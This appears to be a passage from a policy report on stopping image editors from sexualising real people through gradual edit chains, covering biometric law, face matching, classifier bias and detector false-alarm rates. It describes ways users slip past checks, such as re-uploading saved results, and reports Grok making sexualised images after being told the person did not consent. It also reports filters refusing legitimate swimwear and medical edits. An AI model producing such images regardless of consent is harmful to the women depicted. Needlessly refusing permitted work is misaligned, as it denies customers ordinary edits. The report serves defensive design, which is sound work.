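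A provider that links a woman's photos across sessions seems to identify her, even if it never learns her name. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its guidance on video cameras that a system uniquely identifies visitors if it recognises them when they return. Linking photos across sessions works in much the same way. The EU's new ban on tools for intimate images expects providers to have safeguards, but this general duty falls well short of a specific law permitting face recognition.

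The best-known American law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits how often the same person can recover damages for repeated scans, but a service that scanned millions of people would still risk very large damages.

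The plaintiff in *Zellmer v. Meta* was this kind of bystander. He had never used Facebook and sued because the company had analysed his face in photos his friends uploaded. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that BIPA protects non-users too, but he lost because the numerical "face signatures" Facebook created could not identify him. A provider could cite this ruling to defend a brief comparison that stores no data, but it would be less help in defending a system designed to recognise the same woman a week later.

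### Short retention, one account, or opt-in

Keeping templates for only a few days would reduce the damage from a leak and limit the number of faces in each search. It would not remove the legal problem, because both laws apply from the moment of collection. A patient user could also avoid detection by waiting for the record to expire. No published evidence shows how long people pause between the steps of an edit chain, so any retention period would be a guess.

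Limiting the search to one account better addresses the practical concerns. It nearly eliminates false matches between strangers, and the provider can't use it to find a woman in other people's photos. But the provider still makes a template of her face without her consent. Matching images rather than faces within the account avoids that and catches the simplest case, a user saving a result and uploading it again. Face matching mainly adds cases where the user switches to a different photo of the same woman, and the new photo has its own baseline for the cumulative test. That gain seems too small to justify storing face templates for everyone.

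Opt-in provides consent from people who enrol, but the system has to scan everyone else to find them. YouTube states that it detects every face in a new video, including children's, and immediately discards the data for those who don't match. It relies on consent for enrolled people and on legitimate interests for the rest. Since legitimate interests cannot satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR, this position makes sense only if briefly scanning other people does not count as identifying them. That is plausible because the system has no reference templates for them, but it is not settled law.

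Enrolment also requires people to hand over an ID and a face scan, and they may not trust the company with either. When YouTube introduced its tool, experts warned that Google's privacy policy could allow future misuse of the data, according to Biometric Update. YouTube replied that it never trains AI on data collected for likeness protection. Most targets are also private individuals who have no reason to enrol until someone misuses their photo.

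A provider could therefore offer face matching when someone reports an edited picture of themselves. The person could then explicitly consent to a search of recent results for other pictures of them. The search would still have to process other people's faces, but only briefly and for a specific complaint. It would come too late to prevent the first image, but it could find the rest of a chain and block further edits.

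None of these measures applies to editing done with an image model on the user's own computer. Jiang and colleagues ran all five of their editing models from public code on a single data-centre processor, without using a company's image service. A user with suitable hardware can do the same, and there is then no account to review, no stored result to match and no provider to add a watermark. Registries and likeness detection can still help, but only after the image has been made, and only if the user posts it on a platform that takes part.

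## How many legitimate edits would these checks stop?

A check strict enough to catch an edit chain will also stop some legitimate edits, and where abuse is rare, most of the edits it flags will be legitimate. No published test appears to measure how often this happens with clothing edits. The available evidence comes from tests of simpler edits and from audits of nudity classifiers.

Some legitimate sessions look exactly like a consent chain. A swimwear retailer may upload a photo of a hired model in jeans, put her in a one-piece swimsuit and then try a bikini. Someone packing for a holiday may do the same with a photo of themselves. A costume designer may fit a revealing stage outfit onto an actor's photo, and a clinic may edit a patient's photo to show where an operation will leave scars. The exposure score rises in all of these sessions, as it would in an abusive one. What distinguishes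 them is a modelling contract, a patient's signature or the fact that the user is the person in the photo, and an image editor normally receives none of this information.

### What users say the filters block

In *Nano Banana Pro*, a developer forum thread named after one of Google's image models, people who work in fashion describe blocked product images. One who works in lingerie and sleepwear reports that the filter also rejects images requested from text alone. A swimwear designer says it flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Others write that they had to go back to casting models and booking studios, or that they could not make swimwear catalogues at the busiest time of year. One user recommends switching to Alibaba's Qwen, so a strict filter may also push legitimate customers towards services with weaker checks.

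These posts show what kind of work the filter reportedly stops, but not how often, because people whose edits succeed have little reason to post. Many of the complaints also concern invented models. A rule limited to photos of real people would not have caused those blocks, provided the system could distinguish real people from invented ones.

A user on OpenAI's developer forum describes a problem closer to edit chains. The user says the image tool rejected harmless edits of uploaded photos, such as removing a stranger from the background of a holiday picture, because of what the people in them were already wearing. The user also complains of being charged for images that the system blocked during generation. This is one person's account, and another participant called the description of the filter speculative. But such rejections are what one would expect from a check that measures how revealing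 the result is without comparing it with the original photo.

### Harmless edits of risky-looking pictures

Yang and colleagues provide the best figures on blocked edits. Six of the nine instructions in their benchmark are harmless, including three to hide or blur sensitive details.

| Harmless edits | Blocked by Gemini | Blocked by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 14.0% | 11.5% |
| Safe pictures on themes close to a risk category | 10.9% | 7.0% |
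| Unsafe pictures, hiding or blurring only | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary photos unrelated to any risk category | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The first row is an average of the second and third, so the fairest comparison is between the second and last rows. Both use the same instructions and only safe pictures, but Gemini blocked three times as many edits when the theme was close to a prohibited one, and GPT blocked ten times as many. False refusals therefore fall mostly on people whose pictures resemble prohibited ones. Beach photos are in this group, as is almost everything a swimwear retailer uploads.

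The earlier calculation for unsafe sexual pictures can also give the minimum share of harmless requests blocked on safe pictures in that category. GPT blocked 39.6% of all requests on these safe pictures, so even if it blocked every harmfully worded request, it must have blocked at least 9% of the harmless ones. Gemini's minimum is about 2%.

In the third row, both systems made a different kind of mistake by refusing about a fifth of requests to hide or blur something in an unsafe picture, which someone might do to protect the person shown. A check on cumulative change should not block these requests, because covering someone up lowers the exposure score.

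Try-on requests are much closer to what the filters look for than these harmless edits, so their rate of false refusals is probably higher.

Older evidence on text prompts suggests that some systems refuse far more harmless requests than others while providing similar protection. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look risky. In the sexual category, Google's Imagen 3 refused 68% of the harmless prompts and 100% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, used through its developer interface, refused 34% and 98.5%. The rates for harmless prompts overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. Across all the models and types of content, though, the safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898.

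### Classifiers that rate women as more sexual

False alarms also affect women more than men. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three nudity classifiers on about 11,000 web photos of people, treating them all as safe. The worst classifier flagged 18.5% of the photos of women and 0.66% of those of men. The safety checker supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged 5.5% and 4.1%. On a second collection of everyday scenes, that checker flagged women and men at almost the same rate, but the worst classifier still flagged 5.1% of women and 0.8% of men.

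Leu and colleagues did not match the men and women by clothing, which may explain some of the gap. But they found that many of the flagged women were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera, and that the classifiers often reacted to women's faces. Flag rates also varied by age, with the worst classifier flagging 12.3% of photos of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for those aged 30 to 64.

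The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) describes a small experiment in which a Microsoft tool rated the same journalist for "raciness" with and without a bra. The score was below 22% when the journalist was bare-chested and rose to 97% with the bra on, even though a bra covers more skin. The tool also rated a photo of two women in underwear at 96% and one of two men in underwear at 14%. It classified a medical picture of a breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence. Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false positives for women.

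*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) found a gender bias in three classifiers applied to artistic nudes. *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) reports stricter moderation of content about women.

*Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared older classifiers with newer vision-language models on photos from the same web collection that Leu and colleagues used. Two models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women, and models that reason before deciding were not consistently less biased. A provider therefore can't assume that a newer model is unbiased, or guess whether its own model is stricter with pictures of men or of women. None of these studies measured the filter inside a current commercial image editor.

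The effect of such a bias depends on the check. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the exposure score of every picture of a woman. An absolute limit would stop more edits of women than of men. A cumulative test would be unaffected, because the source photo and the result would have the same error, which cancels out when their scores are compared. But the bra experiment suggests that some of the bias comes from particular garments, and an error that appears only after the clothes change would remain in the difference between the scores.

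Low scores for men are also a problem. If a model gives a very low score to a man in underwear, someone can edit a photo of a male colleague to show him in his underwear without triggering either test. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) recommends choosing a filter's threshold with the second aim of minimizing the difference in treatment between groups.

### Rare abuse makes most flags wrong

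Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if abuse is rare. If 100 of a million sessions are abusive, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 abusive sessions and 9,999 legitimate ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are abusive, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

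share of flags that are right = *p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

For half the flags to be correct in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate session in 11,000. Existing tests are far too small to establish a rate that low. The picture-story monitor described earlier raised no false alarms on 990 harmless stories, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags per million sessions.

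The provider can improve these odds by running the detector only where this kind of abuse can occur, on photos of real people after an edit has changed their clothing. Suppose 20,000 of the million sessions meet that condition, including all 100 abusive ones.

| Sessions checked | False-positive rate | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 20,000 with clothing edits of real people | 1% | 289 | 31% |
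| The same 20,000 | 5% | 1,085 | 8% |
| The same 20,000 | 10% | 2,080 | 4% |

The second row is probably too optimistic. Narrowing the check removes the landscapes and birthday cards the detector would have cleared easily and leaves edits by swimwear retailers and holiday shoppers, so the false-positive rate should rise. Even at a 10% false-positive rate, though, the detector would raise only a fifth as many flags as when it checks everything. The narrowing step can also miss an abusive session, which then gets no further check.

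The share of abusive sessions is unknown and must vary widely between services. On the decoy apps AI Forensics ran, about 61% of submissions asked to sexualise the person in the picture. At that share, the detector from the first row would be right more than 99% of the time. A provider therefore needs to estimate the share from its own traffic, and should expect it to change suddenly, as it did on X at the end of December 2025.

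### What a wrong flag costs

How many false flags are tolerable depends on how the service responds to a flag. A response is worthwhile if it prevents more harm in abusive sessions than it causes in legitimate ones. In the first row of the table, 111 flags are wrong for every one that is right, so preventing one abusive result would have to matter more than 111 wrong responses. In the third row the ratio is 11 to one. At that ratio, refusing one edit to each of 11 innocent customers seems justified to prevent a sexualised picture of a real woman, but closing their accounts does not.

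| Response | Cost when the flag is wrong | Limits when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next edit | The user loses one edit | The user keeps the earlier pictures and can try again |
| Return to the source photo | The user has to redo the edits they wanted | The user can upload a saved result in a new session |
| Ask about consent | The user answers a question | The user can lie |
| Human review | The user waits, and a stranger sees the photo | The reviewer may act after the user has finished |
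| Suspend the account | The user loses access to the service and perhaps to paid work | The user can open another account |

When the system returns to the source photo, it discards the latest result and applies the next request to the original upload. To reach the same exposure, the user would then have to ask for the whole change at once, and the check would have both the source photo and the result. This turns the chain back into a single request, which existing checks handle best. A legitimate customer may lose earlier edits, such as a new background or better lighting, but can add them again.

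Asking about consent inconveniences honest users least, but it works only if the system acts on the answer. In the Reuters tests, Grok often produced sexualised images after reporters told it the person did not consent. A user who lies will pass the check, but the lie leaves a record. That may matter under English law, because a creator's belief in consent has to be reasonable.

At five minutes per flag, a human reviewer would need about 840 hours for the first row of the earlier table and 90 for the third. Like the automated checks, a reviewer can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, and would have to ask for a contract or other proof. Review also exposes private photos, including medical ones, to a stranger.

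Suspending an account needs much stronger evidence than a single flag. Waiting for several flags helps less than it seems to, because false flags recur on the same accounts. If the detector wrongly flags a swimwear retailer's edits one day, it will do so again the next, and the retailer will soon have more flags than someone who abused one photo.

### A flat ban on revealing edits

The provider could avoid much of this by refusing to show any real person in revealing clothing, as X's rule for the Grok account does. This is an absolute limit, set lower for real people than for invented ones. The output check can enforce it without the edit history, because a chain of edits, however small its steps, has to cross the limit at some turn and can be stopped there.

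The next table compares a flat ban at an exposure score of 0.50 with the graded check from the earlier example. The graded check allows the score to rise by less than 0.40 from the source photo and blocks any result that scores 0.70 or more.

| Edit of a real person's photo | Starting score | Result | Flat ban | Graded check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third step of a chain from office clothes | 0.10 | 0.58 | Blocks | Blocks |
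| The same step after re-uploading the second result | 0.45 | 0.58 | Blocks | Allows |
| Hired model in jeans changed to swimwear | 0.10 | 0.58 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Beach photo with a new background | 0.60 | 0.60 | Blocks | Allows |

In the first row, "starting score" is the score of the source photo, which the graded check has to keep. The flat ban does better in the second row because it doesn't depend on having the right original. The third row weakens the usual case for graded checks, since the retailer's edit fails under both rules. The graded check's advantage over the flat ban is that it allows the beach photo edit and other edits of pictures that were already revealing when the user uploaded them.

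Graded checks also require a model that can apply different rules to the same picture. *PolicyShiftGuard* includes a family standard that bans swimwear and a lingerie retailer's standard that permits underwear but not exposed nipples or genitals. On nudity examples under such rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 51.0% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 56.2%. A small Qwen model that blocked nearly everything scored 82.4%, so the larger models must have missed many violations. A guard model trained for the task reached 93.3%, but its accuracy across all categories fell from 86.3% to 69.9% when the rules differed from those it was trained on.

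The flat ban is also hard to apply because it requires deciding who is real. One user in the Google thread complains that the editor blocks images it generated itself because it misidentifies them as famous people. A generator's watermark would settle the question only if it also recorded whether the image was made from a text prompt or from someone's photo.

For a general consumer editor, the flat ban is the better default because it is harder to get around by re-uploading and requires no stored photos or face templates. The provider can avoid the ban's least defensible refusals by allowing edits to beach photos that don't change the clothing. It would then need to compare each result with the source photo only when the source is already above the line, to prevent someone from shrinking a swimsuit a little at a time.

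Retailers, clinics and people editing their own photos would need an exception based on consent. Several users in the Google thread propose checking ID, but that proves only that the user is an adult. A business could instead register the models who have signed releases, and a live selfie could confirm that a user is the person in the photo. Comparing two faces produces far fewer false matches than searching a large database, and it involves only people who have chosen to take part.
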